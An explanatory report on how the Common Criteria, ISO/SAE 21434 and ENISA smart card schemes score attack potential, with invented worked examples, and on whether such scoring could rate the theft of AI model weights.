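# Attack potential scoring in the Common Criteria and ISO/SAE 21434, and its use for rating AI model weight theft

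## Security certification, vehicle risk analysis and the theft of model weights

Attack potential measures the effort required to attack a computer system. An analyst assigns points to five factors: how long the attack takes (elapsed time), how skilled the attackers must be (expertise), what they must know about the system (knowledge of the target), what access they need (window of opportunity) and what tools they use (equipment). The sum of these points is the attack potential, and a higher sum means a harder attack.

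Attack potential scoring comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Engineers in the car industry use a version of it under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. AI developers similarly need to judge how hard it would be to steal their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND has produced ratings for this purpose based on pooled expert opinion.

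### Common Criteria evaluations

A bank that orders a million payment cards usually has no laboratory to test the maker's claim that nobody can read the secret keys out of the chip. The Common Criteria exist for such buyers. An independent laboratory examines the product against published criteria, and a public body certifies the result. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries that issue certificates and another 18 that accept them without issuing their own.

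A sponsor commissions the evaluation. The developer, often the same company, makes the product and supplies design documents and other evidence. An evaluator at a licensed laboratory does the technical work, and an evaluation authority, usually called a certification body, runs the national scheme, monitors the laboratory and issues the certificate. The Common Criteria evaluation methodology requires a separate entity for each role, except that the sponsor and developer may be the same, so that nobody with a stake in the outcome can pressure the evaluator. The CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* explains that the process is iterative and that the vendor can address the laboratory's findings while the evaluation is still running.

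Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines the target of evaluation, the thing being examined, as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. The target may be only part of the product on sale, so a listing in a catalogue of certified products does not show that anyone evaluated the whole product. A document called the security target fixes the boundary of the target of evaluation. It also lists the threats the product is meant to counter, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it must have. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, calls the choice of boundary a pragmatic decision, because the security functions have to lie inside it and the evaluation has to be possible, which can depend on whether the source code is available.

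The security target also sets the depth of the evaluation. The Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, are ready-made packages of requirements of increasing rigour. Each package includes a vulnerability analysis at one of five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. In this analysis, the evaluator tries to break the product as an attacker of a given strength would. This strength is called attack potential and is rated Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High.

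| Level of vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must resist | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Packages that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Searches public sources | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Also studies the design documents, without a fixed plan | EAL2, EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Follows up areas of concern in the evidence | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Works through the design evidence by a plan set in advance | EAL5 |
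| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Works through the design evidence by a plan set in advance | EAL6, EAL7 |

The evaluator begins the analysis by listing potential vulnerabilities from public reports, the design documents, and memory of flaws in similar products. The evaluator then removes those that the product's surroundings make harmless. For example, an attack that involves opening a device's case may not matter if only authorised staff can touch the device. The evaluator writes penetration tests for the remaining vulnerabilities, in enough detail for a colleague to repeat them, and then runs the tests.

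When a test succeeds, the verdict depends on how strong an attacker would have to be to do the same. If an attacker within the stated band could exploit the weakness, the product fails, and one failed component is enough to fail the whole evaluation. If the attack would take a stronger attacker, the laboratory records the weakness as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass. For example, if the laboratory extracts a key from a card reader by an attack in the Moderate band, the device passes at AVA_VAN.3 with a residual vulnerability on file, but fails at AVA_VAN.4. Because certification can depend on the band of a single attack, the scheme has a method for calculating it. Evaluators do not have to calculate in obvious cases, but they must report their judgement on each of the five factors for every exploitable or residual vulnerability.

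A pass covers only the threats in the security target, in the environment that the security target assumes. Common Criteria Part 1 warns that a pass does not guarantee fitness for any particular use. The buyer still has to check that its own threats and environment match. The European Union's certification scheme, the EUCC, uses the same five levels, which its regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines by how much evaluation work goes into determining a product's resistance. The scheme moves some of the buyer's checking to an earlier stage. According to a recital of the regulation, applicants should submit an analysis of the risks of the intended use, so that the assessor can judge whether the chosen level is suitable.

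### Risk analysis for road vehicles

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, some of which control the brakes and steering. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), standard number 21434, sets requirements for managing the cybersecurity of these systems from the first concept to the end of the vehicle's life. It requires car makers and their suppliers to follow a process, but doesn't prescribe any particular technology. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is central to that process.

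To analyse a car's braking, for example, engineers begin with an asset, which is something of value whose compromise could do harm. In this case it is the messages that carry braking commands inside the car. They then describe a damage scenario, such as the car braking hard on a motorway for no reason and being hit from behind. Next they identify threat scenarios that could cause the damage, such as somebody forging the braking messages. Finally they trace attack paths, the ordered steps an attacker could take to carry out the threat. An attacker might break into the entertainment system through its mobile connection, cross from there to the car's internal network, and send the forged message.

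The standard expresses risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility. Impact is an estimate of how bad the damage would be. Attack feasibility is how easily an attacker could carry out the attack path, rated high, medium, low or very low. A catastrophic outcome that almost nobody could bring about may therefore deserve less attention than a lesser one that many attackers could. Attack potential is one way to rate feasibility, and the higher the attack potential required, the lower the feasibility. Once the engineers have determined the risk, they can add a control, change the design, or give reasons for accepting the risk or sharing it with another party.

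In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory usually has a finished product and can try the attack it is scoring. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434 starts at the concept stage, when there may be nothing to attack yet, and the people who rate feasibility generally work for the car maker or a supplier. Independent auditors check the organisation's rules and processes rather than redoing each rating.

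Use of ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but the law gives car makers a strong reason to adopt it. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before it can be sold in the countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer must show the approval authority that it operates a cybersecurity management system, meaning organised processes for finding and treating risks over the vehicle's life, and that it has assessed the risks of the vehicle type. The regulation does not prescribe a method, and many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to build the required system.

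### Model weights and their theft

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large number of parameters until the model performs well, and the final values are its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of the RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote, describes them as the parameters "that encode the core intelligence of an AI". The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files, suitable software and enough computing hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

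Theft of the weights is worse than most misuse of a model. A developer that sells access through an online service can watch for dangerous requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. None of these measures work against a thief who has a copy, and the thief can train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The thief also obtains the product of an expensive training run for little more than the cost of the theft. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice the theft for some time, and it has no way to revoke the stolen copy once it does.

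Model weights have to be protected against particular attackers and particular methods. According to Irregular's summary, the RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, here called weight-theft vectors, and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources. It estimates how feasible each vector is for each category of attacker and proposes five security levels, each with a benchmark set of protections. RAND sorts the attackers into five operational capacity classes, so there are 190 combinations of vector and class to judge.

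Whoever sets the security budget needs to know which attackers could use each vector, because a safeguard against one vector may do nothing about another. Disconnecting a server from the internet, for example, will not stop an employee who has taken a bribe. A company that decides it can keep out criminal gangs this year, but not yet a major state, has to know which vectors the gangs could use. If a rating understates the danger of a vector, the company leaves it open and spends the money elsewhere, and if the rating overstates the danger, researchers put up with restrictions that protect very little.

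Common Criteria evaluators assess how capable an attacker would have to be to defeat a chip card. Much the same question applies to the theft of model weights, which is a reason to borrow the scoring method. One reason for caution is that both standards leave out protections and systems that matter for weights. The Common Criteria contain no criteria for organisational, personnel and physical measures that do not bear directly on a product's security functions, and ISO/SAE 21434 excludes back-end servers and other systems outside the vehicle. Weights sit on servers, in buildings with guards and staff, and a thief may go through any of these.

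### Transparency, reproducibility and validity

Whether a points method would produce better ratings depends on whether "better" means more transparent, more reproducible or more valid. A rating is transparent if a reader can see the assumptions behind it and recompute it, reproducible if independent raters reach the same rating for the same case, and valid if it tracks how hard the attack is.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A company keeps its weights on a server in a locked room. It asks two consultants, separately, to rate as easy, moderate or hard an outsider's task of getting in with a copied staff badge. The task is in fact easy. A tester the company later hires copies a badge with a cheap reader and gets into the room the same afternoon.

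Suppose that both consultants explain their reasoning in full. One assumes that the badges use strong encryption and writes "hard". The other assumes that a guard compares faces with photographs and writes "moderate". Both ratings are transparent, because any reader can follow and recheck them, but they disagree and both are wrong. Now suppose instead that the consultants took the same training course, which taught them that badge systems are safe, and that each writes only "hard". The rating is reproducible, but it is opaque and still wrong. Or suppose that one of them has copied badges before and writes "easy" without explanation, while the other writes "hard". The first rating is valid, but it is neither transparent nor reproducible.

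That last result is less useful than it looks, because when two raters disagree, at most one of them can be right, and a company that cannot tell which gains little from the correct rating. Poor reproducibility therefore limits how valid a method can be across all the people who use it. Good reproducibility does not guarantee validity, since raters can agree on a wrong rating.

Part 1 of the Common Criteria says that evaluation should produce objective and repeatable results, but acknowledges that many of the criteria require expert judgement, which is harder to make consistent. It recommends a common methodology and a further check by a certification body. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a technical report on the current edition, describes two approaches to evaluation that differ in how much they rely on evaluators' judgement. In the specification-based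 approach, a community fixes the tests in advance and evaluators carry them out, ideally with no room for interpretation. Results are highly consistent, but nobody tests for attacks the community did not think of. In the attack-based approach, evaluators devise their own tests for each product and can respond to new attacks. According to the report, reproducibility then comes from certification schemes, which are supposed to keep evaluators' approaches alike, and from shared concepts such as attack potential.

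Attack potential scoring helps make different experts' judgements comparable, but its scale is not proven. The Common Criteria methodology states that its point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology and the environment.

Scoring the five factors and adding the points might make ratings of weight theft more transparent, reproducible and valid, but each improvement would need different evidence. For transparency, it is enough to check whether an outsider can retrace a rating from what the raters wrote down. Reproducibility requires a trial in which several people score the same vector without conferring. Validity is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with real attacks, and a company can stage simple ones, such as copying a badge, but not a foreign intelligence service's year-long attempt to steal its weights.

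## How the Common Criteria score an attack

Evaluators calculate attack potential with a table of points in Annex B of the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), by the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB). The methodology sets out the minimum that a laboratory must do in an evaluation. ISO and IEC publish the same text as ISO/IEC 18045:2022. Annex B is formally only guidance, but the CCMB expects evaluators to follow it whenever they calculate attack potential, unless the certification body prescribes another approach.

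The 2022 edition replaced version 3.1, last revised in 2017. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a testing laboratory's summary, most new evaluations under version 3.1 had to start by 30 June 2024. An exception for products that conform exactly to a published set of requirements expires on 31 December 2026. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects the new edition, but in Annex B it changes only cross-references, not point values or bands. In May 2026, DSC iTC (2026), a group that maintains requirements for dedicated security components, still treated these errata as the latest version.

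### The five factors and their points

A score covers the whole effort of an attack, from suspecting that a weakness exists to exploiting it in the product. An experiment that reveals a few bits of a secret key is only part of an attack, so the evaluator also has to consider how an attacker would get the remaining bits, perhaps by further measurements or by trying every possibility. Evaluators need not carry out every step if the complete attack would clearly work, and they often estimate the effort of the later steps.

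| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: no particular expertise | 0 |
| | Proficient: familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product | 3 |
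| | Expert: familiar with the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and with techniques for devising new attacks | 6 |
| | Multiple experts: distinct steps need experts in different fields | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: available to anyone, for example on the internet | 0 |
| | Restricted: shared with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| | Sensitive: confined to particular teams at the developer | 7 |
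| | Critical: known to a few individuals who strictly need it | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited: no risk of detection, and enough samples are easy to get | 0 |
| | Easy: less than a day of access and fewer than 10 samples | 1 |
| | Moderate: less than a month of access and fewer than 100 samples | 4 |
| | Difficult: at least a month of access or at least 100 samples | 10 |
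| | None: the available access is too short or the samples too few | Attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard: readily available, such as a debugger or simple attack scripts | 0 |
| | Specialised: obtainable without undue effort, such as power analysis tools | 4 |
| | Bespoke: specially made, restricted in distribution or very expensive | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke: distinct steps need different bespoke equipment | 9 |

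The evaluator picks one level for each factor and adds the points. The highest possible total is 57.

Elapsed time includes the time to find the weakness, develop a method and mount the attack. The scale stops at six months, so an attack that takes seven months and one that takes seven years both get 19 points.

Expertise is general knowledge of a field, as opposed to knowledge of one product. Adding people of the same kind doesn't raise the score, so several proficient attackers still count as proficient, and a team of cryptographers counts as one expert. If an attack needs people at different levels, the evaluator normally uses the highest level. The 8 points for multiple experts are for unusual cases in which the attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

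The points for knowledge of the target depend on how closely the developer guards the information the attack needs. A product's design may be public because the developer built it from open-source software, or only a handful of employees may know it. If an attack needs several pieces of information, the most closely guarded one determines the points.

The window of opportunity combines how long the attacker has access to the product with how many samples, or copies of it, the attacker can work on. Samples matter most for hardware, because an attack may destroy the chip. An attacker may work elsewhere for months and need the real target for only a few minutes, so elapsed time is long but access is easy. If the window is too small, the attack is impossible in that environment and the other four factors no longer matter. CCMB's examples include a two-week attack on a key that the owner changes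 every week, and a site where regular patrols would discover the attacker. Patrols would not stop an attacker who can reach the product over a network.

Equipment includes software. A protocol analyser downloaded from the internet is standard, an extensive attack program that somebody has to write is specialised, and very sophisticated software can be bespoke. CCMB classifies hundreds of PCs linked across the internet as specialised equipment. If distinct steps of an attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment, the equipment is rated bespoke.

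CCMB acknowledges that the factors are not independent. An expert may finish in a week what takes a proficient attacker two months, and better equipment can also save time. Once somebody publishes an easy-to-use attack tool, a layman may manage what previously took an expert. Evaluators are supposed to look for the combination of factors that is easiest for an attacker exploiting the weakness.

Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table. For example, an attack that needs 20 samples is beyond the limit for easy access but far below the limit for moderate access, so the evaluator can give it anything from 1 to 4 points. A public design that the developer has altered slightly can get between 0 and 3 points for knowledge. This makes the scores less crude but adds another judgement on which evaluators can differ.

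CCMB describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but motivation gets no points. The score therefore measures what an attack would take, not whether anyone will try it. Motivation could mean how likely somebody is to attack, how much the target is worth to them, or how much effort they are willing to spend. Likelihood is hard to infer from motivation except at the extremes, and value is subjective. Developers consider motivation earlier, when they decide which attackers the product should withstand.

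Industries can adapt the table to their own products. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) interprets the methodology for smart cards, which have their own point values. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) interprets it for equipment such as the modules banks use to store cryptographic keys. There is also some precedent for applying the table beyond chips and devices. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) draws largely on Annex B for a method of evaluating login software that is protected only by other software.

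### From a total to a verdict

The total falls into one of five bands, and the band determines which levels of vulnerability analysis the product can still pass.

| Total | Attack potential the attack requires | Strongest attacker the product resists if the attack succeeds | Levels it can still pass | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated attackers | None | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
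| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1, AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4, AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 | None |

The same terms describe both attacks and products, which is confusing because the two ratings are one step apart. An attack scoring 21 points is in the High band because it takes an attacker with High attack potential to carry it out. If that attack succeeds, the product resists attackers only up to Moderate. CCMB uses this case to illustrate a failure at AVA_VAN.5, the level at which a product must resist High attackers. The same product would pass at AVA_VAN.4 if no easier attack succeeded.

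A security target's author can use the table before anyone has tested the product. The author scores every attack that must not succeed and takes the highest total. If that total is in the Moderate band, the product has to resist at least Moderate attackers, and the author can choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

The evaluator scores each possible attack on paper and runs penetration tests where the analysis needs confirming. Only successful attacks count towards the verdict. At AVA_VAN.2, for example, a product fails if an attack scoring 9 points succeeds, but not if the successful attack scores 10.

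After a failing score, a developer can either modify the product or change its operating environment, according to *The public domain* (2009), a presentation by the laboratory jtsec. For instance, the developer could repair a flaw in a maintenance port or require customers to keep the device in a locked room. The second remedy leaves the product itself no more secure, so the certificate depends on customers locking the room.

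Evaluators do not have to search for residual vulnerabilities, but must report any they find. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that publishes the national scheme's rules, limits this duty to vulnerabilities in the next attack potential band up. It reasons that evaluators will typically not recognise weaknesses that need a very high attack potential to exploit. A list of residual vulnerabilities may therefore be short only because nobody looked for more.

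Scores can also go out of date when someone publishes a new weakness or tool. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, says evaluators should search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed between their last search and the final report.

The table applies to one attack at a time. CCMB warns that several weaknesses with high individual scores may together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. The table also doesn't account for luck, so if an attack relies on an unlikely event, the evaluator can depart from the calculated rating but has to justify doing so. Adding up the five factors requires further assumptions, which CCMB does not defend in the annex.

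### A login flaw, scored twice

This example is invented, but the point values are CCMB's. A company sells a gateway, a program that lets employees log in to their employer's network from outside. The company sponsors an evaluation at EAL4, which includes AVA_VAN.3, so the gateway has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers. The evaluator finds that an overlong login message overwrites part of the program's memory. An outsider can use a carefully constructed message to get in without a password.

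The evaluator estimates that finding the flaw and building a reliable message takes three weeks, which scores 4 points for elapsed time. The attacker has to devise a new attack, so the evaluator assumes an expert, which adds 6 points. The evaluator worked from a specification of the login messages that the developer gives to business partners under a non-disclosure agreement, so knowledge of the target is rated "restricted", for 3 points. The attacker can practise on a purchased copy and needs the real gateway for only a few minutes, but the gateway logs malformed messages and an administrator might notice them. The evaluator therefore rates access as "easy" rather than "unlimited", which adds 1 point. A debugger and a protocol analyser are standard equipment and add no points.

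The total is 14, the lowest score in the Moderate band. The gateway passes, and the flaw goes on file as a residual vulnerability.

A colleague reviewing the score argues that the attacker doesn't need the specification, because an expert could work out the message format by watching a purchased copy run and still finish within a month. This lowers knowledge of the target from restricted to public and the total from 14 to 11. The new total is in the Enhanced-Basic band, so the gateway fails.

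The first evaluator might reply that working out the format would extend the job to six weeks, which would raise elapsed time from 4 to 7 points and return the total to 14. The verdict would then depend on whether an expert without the specification would need four weeks or six, which neither evaluator has tested. Because the score is at the edge of the band, other small judgements could also change the verdict. For example, if nobody reads the gateway's logs, access is unlimited, the total is 13 and the gateway fails.

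The certifier can see from the factor scores in the table that the two evaluators disagree about the specification, and can ask for a test. The scores do not show which evaluator is right, but without them the certifier would have seen only "Moderate" and "Enhanced-Basic" and would have had to ask each evaluator for their reasons.

CCMB gives a worked example of a system whose users log in at terminals with a number of four to six digits. All the digits must be different, and the system forbids sequences such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case the user chooses only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Removing the seven rising and seven falling sequences leaves 5,026. The system locks a terminal after six failed attempts but resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking it. On average the attacker needs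 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours.

CCMB gives this attack a total of 1 because a layman with standard equipment and no knowledge of the system can succeed within days, given easy access. However, those ratings add up to 2 in the table, with 1 point for a few days and 1 for easy access. Easy access also means less than a day, so 42 hours at a terminal would count as moderate access and raise the total to 5. The total is 1 only if access is unlimited, which is plausible because nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long. CCMB also describes the result as below Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0.

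None of these differences would change the verdict, since any total below 10 fails every level. But a 4-point difference in the score for access would be enough to decide a case like the gateway's.

### What the evaluator records and what the public sees

The evaluator submits the results to the certification body in an evaluation technical report. For every exploitable or residual vulnerability, the evaluator must describe the vulnerability, how they learned of it, which security requirement it violates, whether an attacker could exploit it in the intended environment, and the level and points for each of the five factors. If the evaluator estimated the effort of an attack instead of carrying it out, the report includes the estimate and the reasons for it.

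The instructions for repeating the penetration tests are in separate documentation, and the technical report gives only an overview of the testing. Evaluators also record why they excluded a potential vulnerability.

Another laboratory can use these records to check the scores, but not to repeat the search that found the attacks, and its own search might find different ones. CCMB accepts that finding weaknesses from memory of similar products "is not reproducible in approach" and relies on documentation to make the conclusions repeatable.

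The technical report normally stays confidential because it contains details of the developer's design and may show readers how to carry out an attack. The public can usually read the certificate, a version of the security target and a certification report, in which the certification body summarises the evaluation. A buyer can learn the AVA_VAN level from these documents and, in general terms, what testing the laboratory did, but normally not the points for individual attacks. A customer of the invented gateway could learn that it passed at AVA_VAN.3, but not that it passed by a single point or that the result depended on a confidential specification.

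The certification body can therefore retrace and challenge attack potential scores, but almost no one else can. Using the same table for the theft of model weights would not by itself change this. An outside reader could recompute a rating only if the raters also published the factor levels and their reasons for choosing them, and a company may be unwilling to publish a detailed account of its own weak points.

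### One column or two

The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999) covered only EAL1 to EAL4. It had one procedure for the strength of security functions, such as passwords that an attacker might guess, and another for vulnerability analysis. Its table of points had two columns, one for identifying a vulnerability and one for exploiting it. The evaluator chose a value for each of the five factors in both columns and added the ten values.

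The current general table has a single column, so each factor gets one value for the whole attack. CCMB still divides an attack into two phases, identification and exploitation. It assumes that identification produces a step-by-step script that an attacker can then use on another copy of the product. The script makes every later attack much easier, but the total does not show by how much. In the gateway example, the expert's three weeks count once, and the score is the same whether the attacker then breaks into one gateway or a thousand. Smart card evaluators have kept separate columns for the two phases, as in a table presented by the French laboratory CESTI LETI.

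## Scoring the first attack and its repetition separately

A bank that issues a million payment cards needs to know how much effort the first successful attack would take, and how much it would take to attack each further card. The first success may take an expert months in a laboratory. Once the expert has written down every step, somebody less skilled may be able to repeat the attack on a stolen card in an afternoon. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, requires evaluators to score the first attack and its repetition separately because buyers of certified cards need to know how hard the attack is to repeat, for example once the instructions are on the internet.

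The identification score covers the first successful attack, including the effort of building any equipment. For the exploitation score, which covers repeating the attack, ENISA assumes that a different attacker has the complete script. This assumption is pessimistic, and ENISA acknowledges that rival criminal groups may keep a profitable method to themselves.

The evaluator adds the points from both columns, because the two phases together make up the complete attack.

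### The European table for smart cards

The current smart card rules are version 2. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies them to certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025, and ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists no newer version. The points below come from the version 2 text that the European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed in March 2025.

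| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| | More than one month | 5 | 8 |
| | More than four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
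| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical: only for teams that strictly need it | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+: known to just a few individuals | 9 | Not practical |
| Number of samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
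| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

If the total for a successful attack is 15 or less, the card resists none of the rated attackers. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists Basic attackers, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

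A day's work scores 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation, so a card scores better if each repetition is slow. Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a card, so they can use the "more than four months" level only if measurements support the estimate. Purchase price is the main criterion for equipment. Tools costing up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke.

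The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity, because ENISA assumes that attackers can obtain cards and work on them for as long as they like. However, attackers can collect only a limited number of cards. If the manufacturer makes *n* cards, identification stops being practical at 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, the limit is 500 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³), again whichever is lower. With 20,000 cards, these limits are 1,025 and 248 samples.

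An attack that is "not practical" on any factor automatically gets the High rating, but what counts as practical depends on how the card is used. An attack that takes a week is useless if the issuer blocks a lost card's individual key within days, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card contains a key for the whole system.

The last factor in the table covers help the laboratory gets from the developer. On an open sample, the evaluator can run test programs without some of the usual countermeasures. On a sample with known secrets, the evaluator knows or chooses the key and can quickly check whether an attack has recovered it. Both save time, but a real attacker might have to steal such a sample or bribe someone for it.

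The evaluator scores the attack twice, once as performed, including points for the special sample, and once as an attacker would have to perform it without the sample. The lower total normally counts. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment needs three weeks with an open sample rated "sensitive" and an estimated five months without one. The identification score is 16 with the sample and 14 without it, so the 14 counts if the exploitation scores are equal. The evaluator rates an attack "not practical" if it is impractical without the sample, the sample is not publicly available, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the function on cards in the field.

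### One attack before and after publication

In this invented example, an attacker wants the secret key in a payment card. An electromagnetic pulse at the right moment makes the chip miscalculate, and the attacker can work out the key from the errors. An expert needs three months to develop the method. The expert then writes a script that lets a proficient person extract the key from another card in an afternoon. Each uses specialised equipment and public information, and needs only one card.

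Later, researchers publish the method and a supplier sells a suitable pulse generator with a detailed manual. A proficient person can now adapt the attack to this type of card in four days.

| Factor | Identification before publication | Identification after publication | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
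| Number of samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | 13 | 7 | 9 |

Before publication, the total is 13 + 9 = 22, so the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers and can pass at AVA_VAN.3. After publication, the total is 7 + 9 = 16, so the card resists only Basic attackers and fails at AVA_VAN.3, though the card is unchanged. If the four days were reduced to less than one, the total would be 15 and the card would fail at every level.

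Publishing an attack does not necessarily lower its score immediately, because under ENISA's definitions, implementing a newly published attack from a research paper still takes an expert. The expertise score falls once procedures exist that a proficient person can follow. The certification body decides when the effort of developing a new type of attack stops counting toward the score, and the European scheme then harmonises that date. A laboratory that already has the method in-house can't treat it as common knowledge, because the score has to reflect the difficulty for outsiders.

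The Commission's regulation also covers certificates already in force. A change in threats may require reassessing an unchanged product. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope.

### What a single column hides

In the general Common Criteria table, the same attack scores 20 before publication (10 for three months, 6 for an expert and 4 for specialised equipment) and 8 afterwards, so evaluators can also record the effect of publication in a single column. But someone who sees only the score of 20 cannot tell whether attacking the next card will take an afternoon or another three months.

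If every card contains the same key, the expert's first success exposes all of them, and nobody has to repeat the attack. ENISA's general rule is to give no points for exploitation in this case, so the smart card total before publication falls from 22 to 13 and the card fails at every level. The total under the general table is still 20, which is enough to pass at AVA_VAN.4.

*PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide to testing chips for connected devices from the industry association GlobalPlatform, contains a similar pair of scores. An expert needs up to a month to find a disturbance, or glitch, that makes a chip accept unauthorised software, and identification scores 11 points. Exploitation adds 2 points for standard equipment if the attack reveals a secret that all the devices share, which brings the total to 13. If the attacker has to repeat the glitch on every device, exploitation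 adds 9 and the total is 20.

Adding the identification and exploitation points together hides how much each contributed. An attack with 13 points for identification and 9 for exploitation has the same total as one with 9 for identification and 13 for exploitation, although the second is harder to repeat. A buyer who wants to know how hard an attack will be to repeat once it is published needs the subtotals.

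Stealing model weights resembles the shared-key case, because a thief who has copied a model does not need to steal it again. The exploitation score would matter if the thief could use the same method on the developer's next model or on another company. Anyone scoring the first theft and its repetition separately would have to state what counts as a repetition.

### Separate tables for other technologies

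ENISA has another two-column table for hardware with security boxes, such as payment terminals, whose casing is meant to protect the electronics inside. The points for samples depend on their type as well as their number. A non-functional device for studying the mechanics is worth 1 point, a functional one with test keys 2, and a fully operational one 4. The evaluator multiplies these points by a factor that rises from 1 for a single device to 5 for more than ten.

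This table also keeps the window of opportunity, since someone may notice an attacker who spends a long time at a payment terminal. Its definitions leave a gap between moderate access, which lasts less than a day, and difficult access, which lasts at least a week, so an attack needing three days of access fits neither. Evaluators measure elapsed time in eight-hour working days and divide unattended machine time by three. ENISA has not yet added advice on rating software attacks.

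Bergé, Furgel and colleagues (2015), in *Addendum to CEM*, proposed a table for separation kernels, the small operating-system cores that isolate programs on the same computer from each other. They took most of their points from an earlier version of the security box table but adapted the definitions to software. For example, an off-the-shelf debugger is standard equipment, one with the attacker's own extensions is specialised, and one the attacker wrote from scratch is bespoke. They broadened the window of opportunity to include the difficulty of getting a copy to experiment on, because some of these systems run only on equipment that is not for sale. Their bands overlap, so a total of 30 counts as both Moderate and High.

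For connected devices, GlobalPlatform uses the smart card points without the factor for open samples. It assumes attackers can get chips before anyone has loaded the secrets onto them. At Level 2 of the scheme, a chip has to resist every attack scoring up to 15 points. The limit rises to 20 points at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4. These limits match the upper ends of the first three smart card bands.

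One of GlobalPlatform's examples, an attack that needs two glitches, mistakenly gives 6 points for a week of exploitation. GlobalPlatform's own table gives 4, so the total should be 21 instead of 23. The result doesn't change, because both totals are too high to count against a chip at Level 3 and low enough to fail it at Level 4. Readers can find the mistake only because GlobalPlatform printed the level and points for each factor.

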